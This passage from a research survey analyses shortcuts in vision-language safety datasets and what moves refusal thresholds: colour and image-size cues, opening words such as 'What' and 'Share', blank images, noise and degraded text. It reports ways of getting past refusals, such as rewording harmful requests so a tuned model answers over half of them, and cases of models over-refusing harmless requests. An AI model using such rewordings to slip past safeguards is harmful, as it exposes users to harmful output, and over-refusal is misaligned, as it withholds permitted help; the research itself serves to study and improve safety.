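$$\hat{H}(Y \mid I) = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\, H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here Y is the label, I is the image, n_i is the number of records that contain image i, N is the total number of records, and p_i is the share of image i's records that are unsafe. H(p) is 1 bit when safe and unsafe are equally likely and 0 when the label is certain. Suppose a dataset has five records that contain three different images.

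| Image | Labels of its requests | H(p) | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | One safe, one unsafe | 1 bit | 2/5 |
| Spoiled food | Two unsafe | 0 bits | 2/5 |
| Beach | One safe | 0 bits | 1/5 |

The conditional entropy is 2/5 × 1 = 0.4 bits. Three of the five records are unsafe, so the uncertainty without the image is 0.97 bits, and knowing the image removes more than half of it. But the beach contributes zero only because it appears once. A low value therefore means that someone who remembers an image also knows its label, but not that they could predict the label of a new image.

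To test new images, the audit feeds each record to a frozen VLM, averages the internal vectors of the image tokens, and trains a linear, image-only probe to predict the label from the average. In the two models tested, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, the image tokens come before the request and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the image vectors contain nothing about the request. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues confirmed this by swapping requests, which left the vectors exactly unchanged.

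The test images must not appear in the training set under another request. When MSSBench was divided by request, 58.5% of its records had an image that also appeared on the other side of the split. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe records, the Qwen3-VL probe caught 88.0% of unsafe records under this split, but only 29.9% when the dataset was divided by image.

### Results for the five datasets

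| Dataset | Records | Images | Images with several requests | Pixel-only AUROC | Label entropy given the image | Image-only probe, unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSafeAware | 1,452 | 445 | 236 | 1.0000 | 0.045 bits | – |
| VLGuard | 1,558 | 999 | 557 | 0.9890 | 0.716 bits | – |
| MOSSBench type 2 | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0.8947 | 0 bits | – |
| VSCBench | 1,788 | 1,751 | 29 | 0.5929 | 0 bits | 0.876–0.890 |
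| MSSBench | 1,200 | 578 | 578 | 0.5861 | 0 bits | 0.884–0.899 |

Colour alone separates MMSafeAware's images perfectly and VLGuard's almost perfectly. The figure for MOSSBench type 2 is less certain because it comes from only 76 images. The pixel classifier does little better than guessing on VSCBench and MSSBench.

The VLGuard result matters most because researchers use that dataset to train refusals as well as to test them. According to *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, its images come from five collections: Flickr photographs sorted by privacy, hateful memes, political memes, pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes, and deceptive advertisements. OpenAI's GPT-4V judged whether each image was harmful. For each harmful image, it wrote one request and a refusal. For each harmless image, it wrote a harmless request with an answer and a harmful request with a refusal.

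The test split has 558 harmless and 442 harmful images. With two records per harmless image and one per harmful image, that makes 1,558 records, the number audited. The 1,116 records on harmless images contribute 1 bit of entropy each and the rest contribute none, so the average is 1,116/1,558 = 0.716 bits, which also matches the audit. The audit therefore almost certainly covered the test split. The training split has 2,000 images and about 3,000 records from the same five collections, so it may well have a similar bias, but the audit did not measure it.

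The same numbers imply that 0.9890 must measure how well colour separates harmful images from harmless ones, not how well it predicts the records' labels. An image-only rule gives both requests about a harmless photograph the same score. Of the unsafe records, 44.2% have harmful images, and the rule can rank these above the safe records. The other 55.8% have harmless images, so the rule can at best tie them with the safe records, which counts as half. The highest possible AUROC for the labels is therefore 0.442 + 0.558/2 = 0.721, which is the ceiling the audit lists for VLGuard. This reading also fits MMSafeAware, whose 1.0000 is slightly above its ceiling of 0.999.

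Even so, the classifier separates harmful from harmless images remarkably well from a colour grid alone. One likely reason is that the two classes draw on the five collections in different proportions, and an advertisement or a meme rarely has the colour layout of a holiday photograph.

### Cues that a colour grid misses

A coarse grid captures little fine detail. For example, adding a single-pixel checkerboard to an image barely changes the average colour of each large cell. The shortcut in VLGuard and MMSafeAware is therefore low-level but not high-frequency. The audit provides no evidence that harmful images in these datasets are sharper or grainier, and a score near 0.59 on the other two datasets doesn't rule out a difference in sharpness, grain or file format.

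Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, examined the image files in six benchmarks and found that image size is a hidden cue in the chat part of MSSBench, where the unsafe images tend to be larger. The rule "unsafe if the longest side is over 640 pixels" labels 82.3% of 1,200 cases correctly. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%. When they chose the cut-off on one half of the data and tested it on the other, they got 640 pixels in 197 of 200 splits, so the cut-off does not come from fitting to the test cases. On VSCBench, the best rule of this kind reached only 51.3%.

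A difference in image size could reach a VLM's language model as a difference in fine detail. An encoder with a fixed input size shrinks large images more than small ones, and Ramos and colleagues showed that linear classifiers can often identify the amount of resizing from the output of encoders like CLIP. Neither audit tested whether size differences reach the language model this way.

Barrios and Barrios released a corrected version of MSSBench chat, with 88 pairs of safe and unsafe scenes. The size rule does no better than chance on this version, but a classifier refitted to several file properties still reaches an AUROC of 0.60.

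### Why VSCBench and MSSBench still fail

The image-only probes reached 0.876 to 0.899 on unseen images from MSSBench and VSCBench because both datasets tie the label to the image. Each MSSBench case has a safe image, an unsafe image and two requests, but the second request only rephrases the first, so each of the 578 images keeps the same label with either request. The audited part of VSCBench pairs one request with a safe and an unsafe image, so the label again depends on the image. When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also gave the probes the request, performance improved in only 4 of 16 settings, always by less than 0.02.

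This failure differs from VLGuard's. A probe that recognises spoiled food or a railway track uses what the image shows, and it fails the audit only because it works without the request. This is clearer in VSCBench, where neither the colour grid nor the image size predicts much, yet the probes do nearly as well as on MSSBench. They must be using something richer than either, possibly the hazard itself.

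The probes' poor transfer between the two datasets counts against that explanation. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other scored between 0.48 and 0.67, while probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.80 to 0.98. A general detector of dangerous scenes should transfer better, but the datasets may contain different dangers, and the audit does not establish the cause.

### Does a fine-tuned model use the colour shortcut?

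Both audits identify rules that a model could exploit, but neither involved training a model to refuse. Finding out whether a model does exploit these rules requires testing one that has been fine-tuned. Published results on VLGuard give a partial answer.

LLaVA-1.5, trained on its ordinary data plus VLGuard's training split, answered only 0.90% of the harmful requests about harmless images. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that this model refused only 4.48% of the harmless requests. Both kinds of request come with the same photographs, so the model must be using the text to tell them apart, not colour or anything else in the image. It could still be relying on the phrasing rather than the meaning, or using colour for the harmful images, where every request calls for a refusal.

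### Shortcuts in the wording

Chen and colleagues counted the opening words of the requests in VLGuard. More than 80% of the harmless ones begin with "what", while "share" opens only harmful ones. The instructions to GPT-4V probably explain much of this. GPT-4V had to write a question about understanding each harmless image, and such questions naturally begin with "what".

To test whether the fine-tuned model had learned this pattern, they reworded harmful requests to begin with "What". The model gave harmful answers to 0.23% of the original requests. This rose to 24.66% with one rewording, and to 54.98% with three rewordings when a success on any of them counted. Part of the second increase comes from having three attempts, since the rate for LLaVA-1.5 without safety training also rose, from 64.25% to 90.27%. But rewordings that did not begin with "What" remained ineffective, so the opening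 word accounted for most of the increase.

The reverse test gave an even larger effect. A single rewording of harmless requests to begin with "Share" raised the fine-tuned model's refusal rate from 4.48% to 91.76%. The original model refused 0.36% with either wording, so the rewording didn't trigger refusals before fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues replaced the opening word with a blank, removing "What" sharply raised the probability of refusing a harmful request, and removing "Share" lowered the probability of refusing a harmless one.

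The rates of 0.23% and 54.98% correspond to 1 and 243 cases out of 442, the number of harmful images in the test split. If those are the images used, the model stopped refusing more than half of the requests when only the words had changed. Colour separates these images almost perfectly from harmless ones, but the colour shortcut was not enough to keep the model refusing.

Training on SPA-VL, a larger dataset of preferred and rejected responses, produced a different association. Starting a harmless request with "What" raised the model's refusals from about 39% to 79%, whereas the same word had suppressed refusals after training on VLGuard. The word means the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the training data. The word that weakened refusals in the SPA-VL model was "please", which is rare in that dataset, so the model may have failed because the phrasing was unfamiliar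 rather than because it had learned to associate the word with answering.

The wording of test data can also reveal the answer. With the image removed, the best of 14 open models that Barrios and Barrios tested still ranked unsafe cases above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.914 on HoliSafe, another safety benchmark. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues took 198 photographs from MOSSBench, each paired with one harmless and one harmful request, and replaced every photograph with a grey canvas. A probe on Qwen3-VL still reached 0.9645, and it reached 0.9760 on the 133 pairs that contained no word from a list of 80 hazard terms. A high score on such data is therefore no evidence that a model used the image. These results don't prove that the models relied on superficial phrasing, because the meaning of a request can be harmful without any image.

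This may explain part of the disagreement over whether refusals learned from text carry over to images. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that the requests in many multimodal benchmarks already describe what is risky in the image, and that on those benchmarks, safety training on text alone does as well as training with images. On its own benchmark, where the requests do not reveal the risk, models trained on text alone did worse than those trained with images.

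### When the text overrides the image

If a model relies on suspicious wording, it should keep refusing after a harmless image replaces the harmful one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization*, tested this by swapping the images in ten harmful requests that a VLM had handled correctly. In one example, a user asks how to transport "these items" from the Mexican border to the United States. The correct response is to refuse if the picture shows drugs and to help if it shows a suitcase. After the swap, the share of correct responses fell by 50%, because the model continued to treat harmless requests as dangerous. They use the term modality cheating for cases where the text misleads the model into ignoring the image.

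Ten cases give only a rough estimate. The researchers also chose only cases the model already got right, so the score could only stay the same or fall. Still, the result would be hard to explain if refusals depended mainly on the image, whether its meaning or its pixels.

### What the remedies achieved

Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose its ability to respond to harmful requests instead of training it to refuse them. They tested two versions. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes the model's output on harmful requests away from what the original model would have produced. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on harmful requests towards a random vector. Both also train on ordinary examples to preserve normal behaviour.

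NPO and RMU made LLaVA-1.5 much less sensitive to opening words. After three rewordings with "What", the model gave harmful answers to 12.92% of harmful requests with NPO and 10.18% with RMU, compared with 54.98% after refusal training. After one rewording with "Share", it refused 11.69% of harmless requests with NPO and 7.56% with RMU, compared with 91.76% after refusal training. Accuracy on four ordinary question-answering tests fell by less than two percentage points.

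However, the unlearned models often avoided harm without refusing. The table gives their responses to harmful VLGuard requests in the original wording.

| Training | Harmful answer | Irrelevant answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.25% | 30.09% | 5.66% |
| Refusal training | 0.23% | 0% | 99.77% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 46.42% | 51.09% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 93.96% | 4.75% |

RMU almost never produced a refusal, so its results are little help in learning how to make refusals depend on meaning. Its low refusal rates on harmless requests may also make it look better than it is, because they measure only refusals. An irrelevant reply to a harmless request that begins with "Share" would not count against the model.

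Chen and colleagues argue that unlearning avoids the shortcut because it does not use safety labels. Unlearning does not use refusals as targets, but it still divides requests into those to forget and those to retain, and an opening word can still separate the two groups. The sensitivity that remains after unlearning is consistent with this.

Li and colleagues address the neglect of images more directly. Their method, blind preference optimisation, starts from the usual pair of a better response y_w and a worse one y_l. It adds a response y_b that the model gives when the image is missing, and treats it as another response to avoid:

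$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big) + \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_b)\big)\big]$$

In this formula x is the image and request, and r(x, y) measures how much more probable response y is than before training. The function σ converts a difference into a value between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as y_w gains probability relative to both alternatives. The responses y_w and y_b are meant to differ mainly because only y_w takes the image into account.

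On the researchers' own test set, the share of safe responses from LLaVA-1.5 rose from 61% to 82% with ordinary preference optimisation and to 89% with the blind version. Training on the blind pairs alone left it at 61%, so they helped only when combined with the ordinary pairs.

The MM-SafetyBench results cast doubt on the explanation that the model had learned to pay more attention to images. The average attack success rate was 66.5% before training, 60.9% after ordinary preference optimisation and 56.9% after the blind version. But the blind version's whole advantage comes from requests without an image, where attacks succeeded 58.0% of the time, compared with 75.6% after ordinary preference optimisation. The blind version did slightly worse on average over the three kinds of request with an image, at 56.5% compared with 56.0%.

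These scores also measure only whether responses to risky requests are safe, so a model could improve its scores just by refusing more often. Li and colleagues do not report repeating the image swap after training, which would have tested whether the model now helps the user with the suitcase.

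## Testing refusals while the meaning is held fixed

Li and colleagues changed what a picture showed and kept the user's words the same. The reverse test keeps the meaning of a request fixed and changes the image in ways that should not matter. If the refusal rate changes, something other than meaning influences refusals.

The simplest image that leaves a request's meaning unchanged is a blank one. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* tested 17 open models in 22 settings, where a setting is one model with its reasoning mode either on or off. The requests came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal. Of these, 655 were harmful, and 1,319 were harmless but sounded risky, such as a question about creating a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. None mentioned an image. Each model answered every request once as text alone and once with a blank white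 image of 1,024 by 768 pixels attached. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether each answer was a refusal.

### Separating strictness from discernment

A model may refuse fewer harmful requests because it has become worse at recognising harm, or because it has become more permissive about everything. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates the two. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then

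$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The formulas assume that each request produces a signal inside the model, which refuses when the signal exceeds a cut-off. They also assume that the signal strengths for harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, d′, measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The refusal threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A lower c means more refusals. The study reports how far c falls when an image accompanies the request, so a positive shift means a stricter model.

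The two models below moved in opposite directions. The z values include a small correction that keeps them finite at 0% and 100%.

| Model and input | Harmful refused | z(H) | Harmless refused | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, text only | 90.1% | 1.28 | 40.0% | −0.25 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, with canvas | 96.8% | 1.84 | 74.1% | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, text only | 61.8% | 0.30 | 20.9% | −0.81 | 1.11 |
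| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, with canvas | 29.3% | −0.54 | 4.8% | −1.66 | 1.12 |

Because c is minus the average of the two z values, the shift is their average rise. For Qwen3-VL-2B, z(H) rose by 0.56 and z(F) by 0.90, so the shift was +0.73. The model became stricter and somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, since d′ fell by 0.34.

With the canvas attached, LLaVA refuses fewer harmful and harmless requests but separates the two about as well as before. On the z scale, the two refusal rates fell by almost the same amount, so the shift is −0.85 and d′ hardly changes. In percentage points, refusals fell further for harmful requests than for harmless ones (32.5 points compared with 16.1), but this is because the harmless rate started at 20.9% and had little room to fall.

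The canvas clearly shifted the threshold (the 95% interval excluded zero) in 17 of the 22 settings. The threshold became stricter in ten and looser in seven, with shifts from −0.95 to +0.76. Sixteen of the 17 shifts remained clear after a correction for making 22 comparisons, and a second judge model agreed with the first on 95.3% of answers. A direct comparison of each request's two answers, which does not require the bell curves, showed clear changes in refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in 14 settings. In all 14, both changes were in the same direction.

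### A white canvas has much the same effect as a photograph

A uniform canvas contains only the zero frequency, so it has no edges, texture or grain, although a model's software may add an edge or two by padding the canvas with another colour to fit a fixed shape. If fine detail caused the shift, photographs should produce a large shift and the canvas should produce none.

The researchers repeated the test with one everyday photograph, and again with twenty photographs in rotation. They also replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same token length, to check whether any longer input would have the same effect. The table shows threshold shifts for seven settings, including the three in which the photographs and the canvas differed most. The researchers turned reasoning off in every model that allows it.

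| Model | Blank canvas | One photograph | Twenty photographs | Filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.73 | +0.86 | +0.67 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.69 | +0.63 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | +0.64 | +0.52 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | +0.48 | +0.69 | +0.66 | +0.08 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | −0.05 | −0.38 | −0.54 | +0.29 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
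| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | −0.85 | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.09 |

Across all 22 settings, the shift from the canvas correlated at 0.97 with the shift from one photograph and at 0.93 with the shift from twenty. The average size of the shift was also nearly the same, at 0.42 for the canvas and 0.43 for both photograph conditions. Fine detail therefore cannot cause the shift that the canvas and photographs share. Average colour is also an unlikely cause, because everyday photographs are seldom as bright as a white canvas, but the study did not test canvases of other colours.

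Photographs had some effect of their own. With GLM-4.6V-Flash, the canvas made no clear difference, while the photographs made the model looser. Any difference between a photograph and a blank canvas could be responsible, including objects, colours and texture. In 20 of the 22 settings, however, these differences together changed the shift by no more than 0.25 for the single photograph. Their separate effects could be larger and cancel out.

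Image size mattered little. In 11 of the 12 settings where the researchers could shrink the image, the smallest version still produced at least 77% of the full shift. Filler text reproduced the effect in only 4 of the 15 settings where they could compare it with a clear shift. The longer input alone may have caused the shift in those four, which include Gemma-3-12B, but in the other 11 the presence of an image moved the threshold.

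Some of the drop in refusals on MM-SafetyBench may therefore have come from attaching an image, regardless of its content. A fair test would pair the full text of each request with a blank image and use the resulting refusal rate as the baseline.

The blank-image results apply to requests that are complete without a picture. When the harm is in the picture, fine detail may still matter a lot.

### Two versions of LLaVA that moved in opposite directions

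The canvas made LLaVA-1.5 Clean looser and LLaVA-1.5 Mixed stricter. Both are 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 released with VLGuard. They presumably share LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder, although *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* does not confirm this. If they do, the encoder's sensitivity to different spatial frequencies cannot explain why they shifted in opposite directions.

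Training data could explain it. The name "Mixed" suggests that this version was trained on LLaVA's ordinary data together with VLGuard's safety examples. Consistent with this, Mixed refused 87.2% of the harmful requests when they were given as text alone, while Clean refused 61.8%. The paper does not list the training data for either version, so this is an inference. It has some support from earlier work by Ding and colleagues, which, according to the paper, found that a white image raised refusals after fine-tuning on VLGuard.

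The mechanism may be another shortcut. Every refusal in VLGuard's training data comes with an image, so a model could learn to refuse more readily whenever an image is present. Blurring or sharpening the image would not remove that shortcut. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the study does not explain why any particular model became stricter or looser.

### How the canvas reaches the decision

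In 19 settings the canvas came after the request. Tokens draw only on earlier ones, so the model processed the words of the request exactly as it would have without an image. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of these settings, so in those the image must act later, on the tokens that close the user's turn or on the answer itself.

To test this, they kept the canvas but blocked every later position from using its tokens. The table gives refusal rates for one set of requests per model.

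| Model and requests | Text only | With canvas | Canvas blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking moved the refusal rate back towards its text-only level in all five models, though the change in Kimi-VL could be due to chance, because that test used only 100 requests. The result is harder to interpret for the two LLaVA models, because their image comes before the request and may also have changed how the model processed the words.

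The researchers then measured the model's activity along a refusal direction at the last input token. The change in this measure accounted for 56% of the extra refusals of harmless requests in Qwen3-VL-8B and 81% of the lost refusals in LLaVA-1.5 Clean. In MiMo-VL, the change had the expected sign but predicted about twice the observed fall in refusals. The measure did not change with the canvas in Kimi-VL or LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, so Clean and Mixed may differ in how an image affects them and not just in their refusal directions.

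The most direct evidence comes from an intervention on Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers calculated the average change that the canvas made to the model's activity at the last input token. When they added this change to the model's activity on 100 harmless text-only requests, refusals rose from 44 to 65. When they subtracted it on the same requests with the canvas attached, refusals fell from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. The change at this one position accounts for about half of the canvas's effect in this model, and the requests were the same throughout.

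This result, like the component that D'Incà and colleagues found in all images, suggests that an image can affect refusal through something unrelated to its content.

### Does the text decide?

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* is mainly about the neurons behind refusals, but it also concludes from a test of ten open models that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". According to the blank-image study, this is incorrect.

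The neuron paper's behavioural test combined each of 472 harmful intents with three kinds of text and eight image conditions. The text was the harmful request itself, an unrelated everyday request, or a fixed template that described the image as showing an activity and asked for detailed steps to perform it. The image conditions included no image, a blank image, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture and an image of the harmful request in writing.

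Without an image, the models refused an average of 92.6% of the harmful requests and 2.6% of the everyday ones. Adding a blank image changed the refusal rate for harmful requests by at most ten percentage points in any model. By this comparison, refusal depends far more on the text than on the image.

Five models appear in both studies, and their results on harmful requests are similar. The table gives refusal rates without an image and then with a blank one.

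| Model | Harmful requests, neuron paper | Harmful requests, blank-image study | Harmless but risky-sounding, blank-image study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% → 95.6% | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% → 98.5% | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% → 97.0% | 97.1% → 97.9% | 40.6% → 42.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 99.2% → 99.1% | 87.4% → 83.9% |
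| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% → 91.2% | 95.4% → 89.6% | 31.5% → 27.8% |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the two studies measured nearly the same refusal rates on harmful requests, but only one also used requests near the model's refusal threshold. This model's shift of 0.52 would raise a refusal rate of 97% to about 99%, but a rate of 50% to about 70%. The neuron paper used plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests, where the same shift is hard to see. It also did not include the models whose refusals the canvas reduced most.

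The conflict is therefore mostly about phrasing. The text does matter more, even by the blank-image study's figures. In all 22 of its settings, d′ for text alone, which reflects the difference between harmful and harmless wording, was larger than the shift from the canvas, though the two were fairly close in LLaVA-1.5 Clean, at 1.11 and 0.85. But the image can change a third of the answers to requests near the threshold, so "not the image" is wrong if it means that the image has little influence.

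Other results in the neuron paper also count against that reading. When a harmful picture accompanied an everyday request, refusals rose from 2.6% to 18.0% on average. With the fixed template, all ten models refused more often for images of harmful writing than for harmful pictures. Refusal rates ranged from 61.7% to 100% for the writing and from 10.4% to 93.4% for the pictures. Since the template's wording was the same in both cases, the difference came from the images.

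The paper's explanation is that the models read the writing and respond to it as they would to text. But images of writing also have sharper edges and plainer backgrounds than most pictures, so this comparison alone does not show whether the models reacted to the words, the edges or the background.

Both studies used open models, and there is less evidence about closed ones. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash refused 1.06% of one set of moral dilemmas when they were shown as text and 0.51% when they were shown as images, but such low rates are weak evidence of a difference.

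### Harmful words on a noisy background

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) tested whether models react to the words in an image or to how the image looks. They wrote 1,200 harmful instructions and paired each with a harmless one of the same structure, for example by changing "stolen goods" to "woven goods". They turned both into images with the same font and margins, and asked 18 models only to "Describe the image."

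The twins differ by a few letters, so their low-level statistics are almost the same. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the harmful images and 0.6% of the harmless ones. Its refusals in this test therefore depend on what the words mean and cannot be a reaction to sharp lettering itself. The request itself was harmless, however, and Ren and colleagues consider the ideal answer to be a description with a warning rather than a refusal.

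Ren and colleagues then changed the look of the images while keeping the words readable. They put random noise or a photograph behind the text, rotated the text, or shrank the letters. The noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate for harmful images from 0.70 to 0.82. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model on noisy adversarial images, so that noise itself makes it more likely to refuse. Spectral bias would allow such a shortcut, but this explanation is a conjecture, since they did not examine OpenAI's training data.

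The other results make a special reaction to noise less likely. Most of the changes raised refusal rates by 0.05 to 0.12 across the models, so the rise of 0.12 is large but not unusual. GPT-4.1's refusal rate varied by more than 0.25 between versions of the images, perhaps because many of its decisions are close to its threshold. The noise also varies independently from pixel to pixel, so on average it has equal energy at every frequency and is not purely high-frequency.

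The GPT-5 and Gemini models were fairly stable, with average changes below 0.05. For GPT-5 itself, this is partly because it refused only 2.8% of the harmful images to begin with. The shift that takes GPT-4.1 from 70% to 82% is 0.38 on the z scale, and the same shift would raise GPT-5's rate only to about 6%, which would still count as stable. The evidence of stability is better for the Gemini models. In a preliminary test, noise changed the scores of three Gemini models on harmful images by at most 0.03.

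Smaller letters had a much larger effect on one model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, lowering its score from 0.70 to 0.34 on harmful images and from 0.92 to 0.72 on harmless ones. Shrinking the letters moves each word's information to higher spatial frequencies, and the model may have had trouble reading the words. For that model, the small letters did not keep the meaning fixed in practice, even though a person could still read them.

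For some models, the change with the largest effect was translating the instructions into Chinese, which has nothing to do with fine detail. When Ren and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's rate of direct answers to harmful images fell from 0.80 to 0.61, and GPT-5-Nano's fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Refusals can therefore change while the meaning stays the same, for reasons that no analysis of spatial frequencies would reveal.

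### Noise and questions that have no answer

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that noise had the opposite effect on a different kind of refusal. The benchmark consists of 12,158 questions that a model cannot answer from the picture, such as why elephants have gathered by the water. A model should decline these questions because the information is missing, not because the answer would cause harm. The 28 models tested declined only 21.3% of the time on average.

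The experiment used 250 of the images, with 1,000 questions, and altered the images in three ways. Two kinds of random noise generally lowered refusal rates in five Llama and Qwen models. Lower contrast raised refusal rates in some models and slightly lowered them in others. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so small changes may be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a noisy image still contains recognisable patterns, which mislead the model into answering, whereas low contrast hides important details. This is again a hypothesis. They also describe the low-contrast images as darker, but their formula leaves the average brightness unchanged:

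$$r' = 0.2\,(r - \mu) + \mu$$

Here r is a pixel's value and μ is the average over the image. The formula keeps the zero frequency and reduces every other frequency to a fifth of its strength, so it weakens broad shapes as much as fine texture. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.38, or about 97/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is about 24 times the 4/255 limit common in work on adversarial perturbations, and noise that strong can hide objects as well as texture.

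MoHoBench measured whether models admit that they cannot tell, while DUAL-Bench measured whether they decline to describe harmful words, so their results do not contradict each other. Together, they show that noise does not consistently make models refuse.

### What a blurred image can and cannot test

Blurring images seems the obvious way to test whether refusals depend on fine detail. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026, *When Safety Overrides Vision*) used blur, but not to measure refusal rates. They asked three models ordinary questions about photographs, with and without an instruction to be "safe and cautious" and to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. On 2,000 VQAv2 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B abstained from none without the instruction and from 32% with it. Like those in MoHoBench, these abstentions are not refusals of harmful requests.

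Gupta and Chakraborty wanted to know whether the models still used the image when they abstained. They took the first token of each response and compared its score in the model for the clear photograph with its score for a blurred one:

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{corrupt}}$$

In this formula, z is the token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), not the bell-curve function used above, and l is the layer. A large V means the choice of first token depends on what the blur removed. Abstentions remained sensitive to the blur throughout the network, so the researchers concluded that the models detect the answer but don't output it.

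The measurement supports a weaker conclusion because, when the first token begins an abstention, V measures how much the image affects the abstention, not whether the model has the right answer. According to the paper's own captions, the image's influence also weakens in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.6 when they abstain.

A second experiment gives better evidence on VQAv2. The researchers suppressed a refusal direction inside Qwen3-VL, much as other work has done with refusals of harmful requests. Abstentions fell from 32% to 9%, correct answers rose from 63% to 81%, and wrong answers rose from 5% to 10%, so most of the additional answers were right. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, correct answers rose by 27 percentage points and wrong ones by 30, which is no better than guessing. This suggests that the model often had good reason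 to abstain on those questions.

The blur, which had a radius of 30 pixels, was also much too strong to remove only fine detail. If the radius is the standard deviation of the blur, as in common image software, the blur halves the strength of a wave with four cycles across a photograph 640 pixels wide and leaves about 1% of a wave with ten. A face or a bottle would usually disappear along with its texture. A test of whether refusals depend on fine detail would need several weaker blurs, a check at each level that the model can still recognise the content, and refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

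### When the meaning survives but the refusal does not

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found in *FORCE* that images optimised to make a model answer harmful requests depend increasingly on high frequencies as optimisation proceeds. High frequencies can therefore influence refusals when someone searches for the right pattern, but refusals involving ordinary images may not rely on them, because sensitivity and reliance can differ, as they do in CLIP.

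*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusals can weaken when the text in an image has lost quality in ordinary ways but the model can still read it.

That result shows that even when a model recognises a degraded image well, it may not treat it as it treats the original. The meaning reached the language model, but the model often did not refuse. Without this evidence, one could argue that losing fine detail is harmless, because a model that can still read or recognise what is in an image should still refuse. Blurring a clean photograph also barely changes CLIP's summary of it.

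The result does not prove that the models use sharpness as a cue for refusing. The language model may receive a readable version of the words that is unlike the examples in its safety training. Song and colleagues propose instead that deciphering the text leaves less capacity for judging it. Under either explanation, a low-pass filter is a risk as well as a possible defence. A developer who blurs or shrinks incoming images to remove adversarial perturbations has to measure refusals of harmful requests afterwards, because testing only whether the model can still read the text would miss the problem.

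## Separating the image's meaning from its statistics with crossed tests

If a model still refuses after blur or noise is added to an image, it may be responding to the image's meaning or to something else that survived, such as the overall colour or the wording of the request. For evidence that the decision uses meaning, researchers need a test that simpler rules fail. They can build one by crossing, which means varying two things independently and testing every combination.

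### The four-way control

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, who found image shortcuts in five public safety datasets, built a crossed test from the chat part of MSSBench. To each case's two scenes and its requests to act, they added requests that merely ask for a description, which are harmless in both scenes. The result is groups of four, such as this one:

| Request | Fresh food | Spoiled food |
|---|---|---|
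| Describe the dish | Safe | Safe |
| Explain how to serve the dish | Safe | Unsafe |

A score passes the test if it ranks the unsafe combination first in its group. A rule that uses only the image gives both spoiled-food cases the same score, and a rule that uses only the request gives both serving cases the same score. These ties have to be broken at random, so neither rule can pass in more than half of the groups. Ordinary AUROC would be a weaker test, because a request-only rule can reach 0.833 without using the image. It can rank the unsafe case above both description cases and tie it with the other serving case, which gives (1 + 1 + ½)/3.

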